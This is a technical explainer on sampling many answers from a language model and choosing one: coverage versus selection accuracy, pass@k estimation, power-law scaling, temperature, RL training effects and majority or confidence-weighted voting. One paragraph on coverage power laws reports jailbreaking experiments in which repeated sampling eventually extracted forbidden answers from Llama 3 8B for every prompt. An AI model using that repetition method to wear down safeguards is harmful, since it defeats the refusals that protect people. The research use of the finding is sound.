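# Sampling many answers and choosing one: best-of-N selection, voting and process reward models

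## What it means to sample many answers and return one

Repeated sampling means running a language model several times on the same prompt and reducing the responses to one answer. The model's weights don't change, and all of the extra computation happens after the question arrives. Researchers therefore classify it as "test-time scaling", the general term for using more computation to produce answers from a model that has already been trained.

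Repeated runs differ because the software picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, weighted by probabilities from the model. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software draws one token and appends it, then the model computes new probabilities for the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs come out the same or nearly so. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often. One such token near the start of a solution can change the result. For example, if one run of an arithmetic problem subtracts where another divides, every later line builds on that step and the two runs finish with different numbers.

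The generator is a model M that maps a prompt x to a distribution over responses. The software draws N complete responses, called candidates, $y_1,\ldots,y_N$, independently from $M(\cdot\mid x)$. Aggregation is any rule that turns these candidates into one returned answer, $\hat{y}$. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) uses this setup and states the assumption that the candidates differ enough for the choice among them to matter. In that paper's experiments on open-ended text, the candidates did not differ enough, and every selection rule did about as well as returning an arbitrary candidate.

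Much of the procedure's present form comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021), which tested it with GPT-3 models on grade-school arithmetic. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each test problem at a high temperature, used a second model to estimate the probability that each was correct, and returned the solution with the highest estimate. This raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Cobbe and colleagues credit the idea to Nichols and colleagues, who sampled and ranked continuations for a storytelling system in 2020.

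The other way to use more computation on a question is to extend a single chain of reasoning instead of starting new ones. The two methods are easy to combine. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using the equivalent of 256 samples per question, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, and a trained scoring model to choose the answer.

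### Coverage, selection accuracy and the gap between them

On a benchmark where every response is either right or wrong, pass@1 is the average probability that a single candidate is correct, which is the accuracy a user gets by asking once. Coverage, which many papers write as pass@N, is the share of problems on which at least one of the N candidates is correct. Selection accuracy is the share of problems on which the returned answer is correct. The selection gap is coverage minus selection accuracy, or the share of problems on which the generator produced a correct candidate but the aggregation rule returned a wrong answer.

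Pass@N, or coverage, is an upper limit on the accuracy of a system that samples N answers and returns one. Because its notation resembles pass@1, it can be mistaken for the system's actual accuracy. The system reaches this limit only if it can recognise a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one. Computing coverage requires checking the pool against an answer key, which a deployed system does not have. As N grows, coverage cannot fall, but selection accuracy can rise, stall or fall.

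Picking a candidate at random yields, on average, a selection accuracy equal to pass@1, so a rule that requires any extra computation should do better than that. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that a perfect selector raises selection accuracy to coverage. Most rules fall between the two, but a misleading score can push a system below the accuracy of a single attempt.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write selection accuracy as a product:

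$$P(\text{returned answer correct}) = P(\text{pool contains a correct candidate}) \times P(\text{returned answer correct} \mid \text{pool contains one})$$

They call the first factor coverage and the second conversion. Their measurements show that the two can differ widely in current models. GLM-5, one of the cheaper reasoning models, wrote three programs for each of 100 competition problems, then read all three and chose one to submit. At least one program was correct on 88 problems, so coverage was 88%. The submitted program was correct on 55, so conversion was 55/88, or 62.5%, and the selection gap was 33 points. The same model solved 66 problems when it answered only once.

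On 27 of the 33 lost problems, the selection stage returned no valid choice. Yang and colleagues then applied another rule to the same saved programs, unchanged, and returned whichever one passed the most example tests supplied with the problem. Correct submissions rose from 55 to 87.

A selection stage can fail because of a bug, which an engineer can fix, but it can also run as intended and choose badly. On 60 mathematics problems in the same study, Qwen3-Next generated three candidates per problem. At least one was correct on 38 problems, but the model submitted a correct answer on only 30, and all eight losses came from choosing a wrong candidate. It had solved 31 when answering once. A difference of one problem is noise, so the model seems to have used several times the computation without any benefit, even though its candidates included correct answers to seven more problems than it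 had solved in a single attempt.

The gap can be much wider with larger pools and a weaker generator. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed a public collection of 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, all from a model with about one billion parameters. A single answer was correct about 27% of the time. Coverage was 88%, but the most common answer was correct on 45% of problems, so voting succeeded on about half of the problems whose pools contained a correct answer.

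*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) defines "oracle-gap recovery" as the share of the gap between pass@1 and coverage that a selection rule closes. For the 256-answer pools, that is (45 − 27) / (88 − 27), or about 30%. Low recovery means that the system already generates correct answers but needs a better way to pick them. If recovery is high and accuracy is still poor, the selection rule is working well and the generator needs to produce better answers.

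Terminology varies between papers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "coverage" and "precision", where precision is how often one can identify the correct samples in a collection. Bay and Yearick call the selection gap the "identifiability gap". Other papers call coverage "oracle" accuracy or "oracle best-of-k", after an imaginary selector that always picks a correct answer when there is one.

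These definitions have two limits. First, the product above holds only when the returned answer is one of the candidates. A model that reads the candidates and writes a new answer can in principle be right where all of them were wrong, and selection accuracy may then exceed coverage. Second, for agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, a candidate is a whole sequence of actions, and drawing N of them assumes that the system can discard the ones it does not want. Brown and colleagues could do so when their models repaired code, because every attempt started from a fresh copy. When an agent sends messages or changes records in live accounts, the effects of its failed attempts remain. Yang and colleagues had their agents draft several plans and carry out only one, which leaves coverage undefined because nobody learns whether the other plans would have worked.

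### Checkers, reward models and judges

A verifier is anything that scores or accepts candidate answers. Verifiers differ greatly, and how far to trust a selected answer depends largely on which kind selected it.

A checker is a program that applies a fixed test, such as a suite of unit tests for code or a proof assistant that checks a formal proof line by line. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a model trained to give one score to a whole response, while a process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each reasoning step. A judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate candidates, one at a time or against each other, with no special training for the task.

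The ORM and the PRM differ in both their training labels and their output. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their ORM to predict whether a solution was correct, a label they could obtain automatically by comparing the final answer with the key. For the PRM, they paid people to mark individual steps as right, wrong or unclear. Step scores locate an error, which a single score cannot do, but ranking whole solutions requires one number per solution. The formula that combines the step scores into that number is called a step-score rule. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Other rules use the minimum, the mean or the last score, and the choice of rule can change which solution ranks first.

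All of these verifiers can make mistakes. A proof assistant is the most reliable, provided that the formal statement matches the question. Because a test suite is finite, a wrong program may pass every test. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning, and the ORM then learns from them as though they were sound. System builders accept imperfect scores because, as *FUSE* (2026) explains, the alternative is to have human experts label the responses, which takes time and money. Where an automatic checker exists, it is cheaper than either option. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) observes that automatic checking depends on an existing specification or reference answer, while a trained model can score a response to a question that nobody has solved.

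### Eight candidates for one problem

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the correct answer to an arithmetic word problem is 18. A generator produces eight candidates, c1 to c8, each with three reasoning steps. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the step looks more likely to be right.

| Candidate | Final answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
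|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 20 | .90 | .60 | .70 |
| c2 | 20 | .85 | .50 | .60 |
| c3 | 20 | .90 | .50 | .50 |
| c4 | 18 | .80 | .90 | .80 |
| c5 | 18 | .75 | .80 | .90 |
| c6 | 24 | .30 | .90 | .95 |
| c7 | 15 | .60 | .40 | .30 |
| c8 | 16 | .70 | .30 | .20 |

Two of the eight candidates, c4 and c5, are correct. The estimated chance that the generator solves the problem in a single attempt is therefore 2/8, or 25%, and picking a candidate at random from the table succeeds equally often. Because the pool contains a correct answer, the problem is covered, and drawing more candidates cannot change that. Whether the system returns 18 depends entirely on the selection rule, which can use the answers, the scores and the text of the solutions, but not the fact that 18 is correct.

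### Ways to aggregate

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. This is simple when each candidate ends in a number, and *$V_1$* (2026) finds that voting by exact match is common in mathematics, while executable tests serve the same purpose for code. Two paragraphs of free text almost never match word for word, so a system has to group them by meaning before it can count votes.

Reward-guided search differs from the other methods because it scores candidates before they are complete. A model scores each prefix, the first few steps of an unfinished solution, and the generator continues only, or mostly, the better ones. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, classify such searches as a hybrid of parallel sampling and sequential reasoning.

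The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Voting and running supplied tests use no further model tokens, whereas a judgement can take as much computation as another answer, according to Yang and colleagues. Comparing answers with each other multiplies the number of model calls. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that compares its own attempts two at a time and repeatedly moves the winner up, much as a sorting routine would, so each extra candidate requires at least one more comparison.

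Working systems often apply several selection rules in sequence. For the "high compute" result in its September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each software repair in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, discarded those that broke the tests already visible in the code, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. This method scored 82.0%, compared with an average of 77.2% for single attempts. The tests remove attempts that are demonstrably bad, so the scoring model only has to compare those that remain.

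| Way to aggregate | How it arrives at one answer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Returns the final answer that most candidates give, even if they are fewer than half | Comparable answers |
| Test | Returns a candidate that passes, or the one that passes most tests | A checker |
| Score (best-of-N) | Returns the candidate with the highest score | A trained model, usually an ORM or a PRM |
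| Reward-guided search | Scores prefixes during generation and continues the better ones | A trained model that can score unfinished work |
| Judging | Has a general language model rate or compare the candidates | Extra model calls |
| Writing a new answer | Has a model read the candidates and compose an answer from them | Extra model calls, sometimes a model trained for the purpose |

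## Generating candidates: how many, how varied, and what they cover

Coverage depends on the number of candidates, the sampling settings, and the generator's training. Some choices raise coverage and leave pass@1 almost unchanged. Others raise one but lower the other, and the better choice then depends on how many candidates the system will draw and how well it can pick among them.

### Estimating coverage from a finite sample

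Suppose an engineer has eight candidates for a problem and wants to know how often a pool of four would contain a correct one. Looking at the first four gives a yes or a no that depends on the order in which the candidates arrived. A better estimate averages over every possible group of four. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published the formula in 2021, in a paper on models that write code, and Brown and colleagues use it too. For n candidates of which c are correct, and a pool size k no larger than n,

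$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts all groups of k candidates, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only wrong ones. In the earlier word problem, where two of the eight candidates gave the correct answer of 18, there are 70 groups of four. Fifteen of them contain neither correct candidate, so pass@4 is 55/70, or about 0.79. Researchers average this number over all the problems in a benchmark.

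The formula above gives an unbiased estimate of pass@4. Any four of eight independent draws are themselves four independent draws, so every group of four is a fair trial of pass@4, and averaging over the groups adds no bias. Using 2/8 as the success rate of a single draw and computing 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 0.68. This method's estimates are too low on average because it assumes each candidate is put back before the next pick, so the same wrong one can be picked twice.

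| Pool size k | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The estimate in the last row is 1.00 only because this pool contained a correct answer, and another eight draws might not contain one. Likewise, if all n candidates are wrong, the estimate is zero at every k, but a generator with a true success rate of about 3/n would still fail n times in a row one time in twenty.

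### Why average accuracy does not predict coverage

On a single problem with success probability p, the chance that N independent candidates include a correct one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Using a benchmark's average accuracy as p overestimates this chance across the benchmark when problems vary in difficulty. If half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, ten candidates will include a correct one for 99.9% of the easy half and 9.6% of the hard half, or 55% overall. Putting the average p, 0.255, into the formula gives 95%.

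Current agents show the same pattern on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* that going from pass@1 to pass@5 adds 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The latest version of the benchmark has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI, which supports it, so these gains amount to roughly nine and fourteen more tasks.

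These gains are large, but much smaller than they would be if every task were equally hard. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 43 recorded passes for Fable 5.1 on the 66 tasks, or 65%. If every task had that chance of success, five attempts would cover more than 99% of them, a gain of 34 points. So some tasks must have a success rate far below the average. The model passes others roughly half the time: 21 of the 43 passes failed the same study's check for stability across five runs.

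Newer models have surpassed both of these on single attempts. Artificial Analysis, an evaluation firm, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%.

### The power law and where it comes from

In 2024 Brown and colleagues measured coverage over a far wider range of N than usual. They gave two Llama-3 models 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets: grade-school arithmetic, harder competition mathematics, formal proofs, and competitive programming. On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in public software projects, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each issue. Coverage on that set rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek, the weaker model, solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o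 solved 24.0% for $39.

Very weak models gained the most in proportion. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming, and the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics. The Pythia models solved no programming problems in 10,000 tries, so repetition cannot make up for every gap in training. The 57% may also overstate Pythia-160M's mathematical ability, because a problem counted as solved whenever the final answer matched, and a weak model with 10,000 guesses will sometimes hit the right number by luck.

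Choosing did not keep up with generating. Between 100 and 10,000 samples on the mathematics set, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best improvement from any selection method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. (Votes level off because more draws only make the most common answer more certain.)

Most of the coverage curves fitted a simple form, $\log(\text{coverage}) \approx a N^{b}$, with a and b negative. When coverage is near 1, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the share of problems missed, so under this formula that share shrinks as a power of N. Some curves fitted badly, most clearly those for formal proofs.

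A power law is odd here. On any one problem the chance of missing is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, and that is much faster. The explanation lies in the spread of p across problems. Suppose that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. A small α means that many problems have p close to zero. The expected share of problems missed is then

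$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

B is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The factor (1 − p)^N combines with the power of (1 − p) already in the density, so the integral is another B with β + N in place of β. For large N, the ratio is roughly proportional to N^(−α).

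With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, average accuracy is one third. One draw misses 67% of the problems, ten draws miss 27%, a hundred miss 8.8% and a thousand miss 2.8%. Each tenfold increase in N divides the misses by about three. By contrast, on a single problem with p = 1/3, the chance that ten draws all miss is below 2%.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derives this curve and fits it to the data from Brown and colleagues. The typical exponent is about 0.35, which means that about 45% of the misses remain after drawing ten times as many candidates. Levi caps the curve below 100% because some problems may never be solved, however many candidates are drawn. He also shows that the same curves can be fitted well by assuming instead that successive attempts become less and less independent, so we can't identify the cause from a good fit to the benchmark average.

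In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted each of 128 mathematics problems separately and found that the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it should if attempts are independent. They also proved that a Beta distribution of success rates is only one of the cases that produce a power law across problems. Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. Under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$. The exponent therefore depends on the hardest problems and hardly at all on the rest of the distribution.

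Their account also explains an exception in experiments on jailbreaking, where an attacker tries repeatedly to get a forbidden answer out of a model. With Llama 3 8B, the share of prompts that had not yet worked fell faster than any power law. Every prompt eventually worked, so the data had no tail of prompts that almost never work. The power law on any finite benchmark has to end for the same reason. Once only a few solvable problems remain unsolved, the share of misses falls exponentially towards the share of problems the model can't solve.

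For forecasting, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend fitting the distribution of p instead of drawing a line through the coverage curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold.

### Temperature, top-p, prompts and mixed models

Temperature is the usual control over how much the candidates differ. The generator gives each token i a raw score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores to probabilities after dividing them by the temperature T:

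$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring token is about 55 times as likely as the other at T = 0.5, about 7 times as likely at T = 1, and just under 3 times as likely at T = 2.

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) tested four small Qwen3 models on mathematics, code and social reasoning. Temperatures ran from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, with 1,024 samples per question at every setting above zero. Temperature barely affected average accuracy, but it changed which hard questions a model solved at least once, and no single temperature was best for all of them. Pooling samples from all the temperatures raised the share of questions solved at least once by an average of 7.3 points over 1,024 samples at T = 0.6.

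That comparison is unfair because the pooled runs used about twelve times as many samples, so Wu and colleagues ran a control with Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. At a fixed temperature of 0.7, going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples produced some new correct answers, but none counted as solved problems because another model checked the reasoning and classified them as lucky guesses. Spreading the samples over different temperatures solved two more problems.

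Two problems from one benchmark are weak evidence for a general rule. In one of the paper's examples, the model solved a question in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. Even if the success rate were the same at both temperatures, there would be no correct samples at T = 0.9 about 13% of the time. But spreading a fixed budget over several temperatures takes no extra compute and did no harm at small N, so it seems a reasonable default for anyone with a reliable checker.

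With top-p sampling, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens at each step whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95, and never draws the rest. This protects a single run from the occasional absurd token, but it also limits coverage, because a solution that needs even one token from outside the set becomes impossible. Temperature doesn't have this effect, since every token keeps some chance at any temperature above zero. Studies of coverage at large N tend to hold top-p fixed, often at 0.95, so it is uncertain how much coverage the cut-off loses.

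An engineer can also vary the generator's input. *Revisiting Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used prefix tuning to produce more varied candidates, and reports that the added variety made repeated sampling more effective. Prefix tuning trains short strings of numbers that are placed before the prompt to steer the response. ("Prefix" here does not mean an unfinished solution.) Rewording the prompt by hand is a way to seek the same effect without training, but the paper's result does not show that it works as well.

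Different models make different mistakes, so mixing them can help. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, studied methods in which a model reads earlier answers before it writes the next. On average, 54% of runs had settled into a narrow set of answers within four rounds. When the researchers picked one of three models at random for each call, coverage was 3.3 points higher than with the same number of independent answers.

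The mix combined one strong model, GPT OSS 120B, with two weaker ones. In a test of different proportions, coverage was highest when about 83% of the calls went to the strong model. Final accuracy, however, was highest with the strong model alone, because the weaker ones also led runs away from correct answers. Starting with the mix and moving gradually to the strong model avoided this problem, and accuracy on olympiad problems was 2.2 points higher than with the strong model alone. Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models.

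### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can reach?

Many current reasoning models were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The generator attempts problems, a program checks the results, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make correct responses more likely. This raises pass@1, but its effect on coverage has been disputed since Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

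In mathematics, code and visual reasoning, the trained models scored higher at small N, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at N = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent but adds no new ones.

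A more erratic model makes a wider range of guesses, and lucky ones could produce such a crossover, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes by hand. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's closed only part of the gap, so reduced randomness does not appear to be the full explanation.

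Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted gains and losses question by question, which an average can hide. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model after long reinforcement training, could still solve 2,388 of the questions its base model could solve, but it lost 175 and gained 48 new ones. All eight trained models in the comparison lost more questions than they gained, though the difference was tiny for the 14-billion-parameter models. On a leg-counting puzzle, a related ProRL model was right 28% of the time with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and the trained model 30%.

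The opposing evidence comes mostly from tasks that the base model almost never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B failed a whole family of programming puzzles with 128 attempts at each, then solved all of them after staged reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a vision-language model that found no route through harder mazes in 512 attempts and succeeded on about 10% of two-turn mazes after training. A model with a 2% success rate could fail one puzzle 128 times in a row, but it would almost certainly not fail every puzzle in the family, so it is hard to explain the first result as only a sharpening of abilities the base model already had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that training perfects simple skills, which then combine into chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce.

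Another June 2026 paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's, but with guidance from a teacher on the hard problems. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises the whole coverage curve, so this result is not evidence about what reinforcement learning does alone.

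Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give what seems the best reconciliation. Training typically makes eight attempts per problem. If even one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise its coverage, but it keeps concentrating probability on a few favoured solutions. As a result, the model can no longer solve some other problems that it could solve before. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

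During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts. It stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved, so average pass@256 fell. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. With no correct answers to reinforce, this training works by making the observed wrong answers less likely.

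The proposed method gives most of the weight to such problems. On OlympiadBench, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while ordinary training reduced it to 68.7%. GRPO, a standard algorithm, got a higher pass@1 of 39.6%, so some conflict between the two goals remains. All these results come from one training set and models of one size.

The timing is less settled. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) predicts that coverage shrinks first and may expand under prolonged training. Chen and colleagues saw the reverse, with coverage gaining new problems early and losses accumulating later, but their twenty passes over 7,500 problems may not be long enough to test that prediction.

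The dispute makes little difference to a system that draws a few candidates, because the trained model is ahead there. It matters when a system draws hundreds of candidates and has a dependable checker, because an earlier training checkpoint or even the base model may then cover more problems.

Sampling can also help choose training problems. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, fine-tuned models on problems that the models missed in one attempt but solved within eight. Llama-3.1-8B's single-attempt accuracy on a logic benchmark rose from 50.3% to 62.6%. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.3 points, because eight extra samples recovered a correct answer on only about 2% of its test problems.

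## Choosing by majority vote

Majority voting returns the most common final answer and needs no trained scorer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that a hard problem usually allows several routes to its one correct answer, while faulty routes are less likely to produce matching answers.

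### From text to votes

A program first extracts the final answer from each candidate. Wang and colleagues prompted their models to finish with "The answer is" and took the first number after those words. The program then normalises the answers, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as votes for the same answer. If it misses a match like this, votes for the correct answer are split and a wrong answer can win. Extraction can also fail altogether. Bay and Yearick report no voting result for one set of competition problems because their extractor handled only numbers and could not parse the boxed expressions in the solutions.

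The program then counts the votes and breaks any ties. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) breaks them at random, while *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* takes the tied answer that appeared first. Voting needs at least three candidates to improve on a single attempt, because two answers either agree or tie, and both rules break a tie arbitrarily.

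Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on grade-school arithmetic from 56.5% with one answer at temperature zero to 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 candidates per problem. The much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Most of the gain came from the first few candidates, and the researchers suggested starting with five or ten.

In the eight-candidate example, 20 gets three votes, the correct answer 18 gets two, and 24, 15 and 16 get one each, so the vote returns 20 instead of 18.

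### What the vote converges to

Drawing more candidates can fix this only if 18 is the model's most likely answer and lost the vote by chance.

Let p(a) be the probability that a single candidate ends in answer a, and let m be the most probable answer. The proof that the vote converges to m has four steps.

1. Pick any rival answer a. Score each candidate +1 if it ends in m, −1 if it ends in a, and 0 otherwise. The average score is p(m) − p(a), which is positive.
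2. By the law of large numbers, the average over N independent candidates approaches p(m) − p(a). The lead of m over a therefore grows roughly in proportion to N.
3. Responses have a maximum length and a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many rivals. With enough candidates, m leads all of them at once.
4. The probability that the vote returns m therefore tends to 1, whether or not m is correct.

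The speed depends on the margin γ, the difference between p(m) and the probability of the runner-up. If A answers are possible, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that

$$P(\text{vote returns } m)\;\ge\;1-(A-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

If a model is equally likely to give either of its top two answers, the margin between them is zero, and sampling more candidates won't make the vote consistently favor one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that each answer then wins the vote half the time.

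As more candidates are drawn, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling. On every other problem that the model sometimes solves, drawing more candidates eventually makes a correct vote less likely, even though coverage rises. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that this decline is at least exponential in the number of candidates, $N$. If the correct answer has probability $p_c$ and some wrong answer has a higher probability $p_w$, the chance of a correct vote is below $e^{-N(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{p_c})^2}$.

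Suppose the proportions in the eight-candidate table are the generator's true probabilities: 3/8 for 20, 2/8 for the correct answer, 18, and 1/8 for each of the others. A single candidate is then correct 25% of the time. A vote over 64 candidates is correct about 10% of the time, and a vote over 256 is correct about 0.5% of the time. Coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, passes 99.9% by the 25th candidate.

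A benchmark mixes both kinds of problem, so average accuracy can rise, flatten or dip as N grows. Bay and Yearick analysed pools of 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B on the MATH-500 benchmark. Majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 0.45 by about 64 draws, and the other 192 added almost nothing. On grade-school arithmetic, where Llama-3-8B made 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage was 1.00 but majority-vote accuracy reached only 0.87. The larger Llama-3-70B reached 0.97 because its most common answer was more often the right one.

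Bay and Yearick advise stopping near the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. It measures how many answers the model spreads its probability over. This stopping rule can mislead because it ignores how close the top two answers are. In the worked example, the effective number is 4, but it takes a little over a hundred candidates for the vote to select the answer 20 with 95% probability. The margin between the top two answers is a better guide, and an engineer can estimate it from the same counts.

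### Winning with less than half the votes

The correct answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as no other answer gets as many. If 25% of candidates end in the correct answer, 18, and the other 75% are split evenly among fifteen wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 5% and 18 wins. In the eight-candidate table, 25% of candidates are also correct, but three of the six incorrect candidates give the same wrong answer, so 18 loses by three votes to two.

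Bay and Yearick report that on the MATH-500 pools, the correct answer had more than half the votes on only 20% of problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems on which most candidates were wrong but gave different wrong answers.

A log of right and wrong marks is not enough to work out how well voting would have done, because two correct candidates out of eight can win or lose depending on how many of the other six share the same wrong answer. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) recommends keeping the normalised answers and their counts. From these, its algorithm computes the exact average accuracy of a vote over every possible subset of a given size, much as the pass@k formula does for coverage.

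The winning answer's share of the votes gives some indication of whether that answer is correct. Wang and colleagues found that this share correlated strongly with accuracy on arithmetic problems. But *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that, as more answers are sampled, the share converges to the model's probability of giving its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. A model that consistently makes the same mistake will therefore also show high agreement.

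### Weighting votes by the model's confidence

A weighted vote gives each candidate a weight instead of counting it as 1, then returns the answer with the largest total. In the eight-candidate example, two candidates answer 18 and three answer 20, so 18 wins only if its candidates' average weight is more than one and a half times that of the candidates for 20. The weights can come from a trained scorer such as a PRM, but using the generator's own token probabilities takes less compute.

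Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and the correct one has probability p. If correct candidates carry average weight $w_c$ and wrong ones $w_w$, the weighted vote converges to the correct answer when

$$p>\frac{w_w}{w_c+w_w}$$

With equal weights, more than half the candidates must be correct to guarantee that the vote picks the right answer. If correct candidates carry twice the weight of wrong ones, this threshold falls to one third. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) proves a condition of this form for weights based on how reliably an answer is reproduced. Good weights can therefore raise accuracy beyond the limit of a plain vote. If the weights are based on the model's confidence and it is more confident when it is wrong, the threshold rises above one half and weighting makes the vote worse.

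In the first attempt at weighted voting, Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the model's probability for the whole response, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. The probabilities of different responses were so close that the weights were nearly equal.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, looked for a sharper signal in parts of the response. Their method, DeepConf, scores each token position by the k most likely tokens there:

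$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

C rises with certainty, even though the minus sign makes it look like a measure of doubt. If the top two tokens have probabilities 0.98 and 0.01, the second token's large negative logarithm raises C to about 2.3. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, C is about 0.8.

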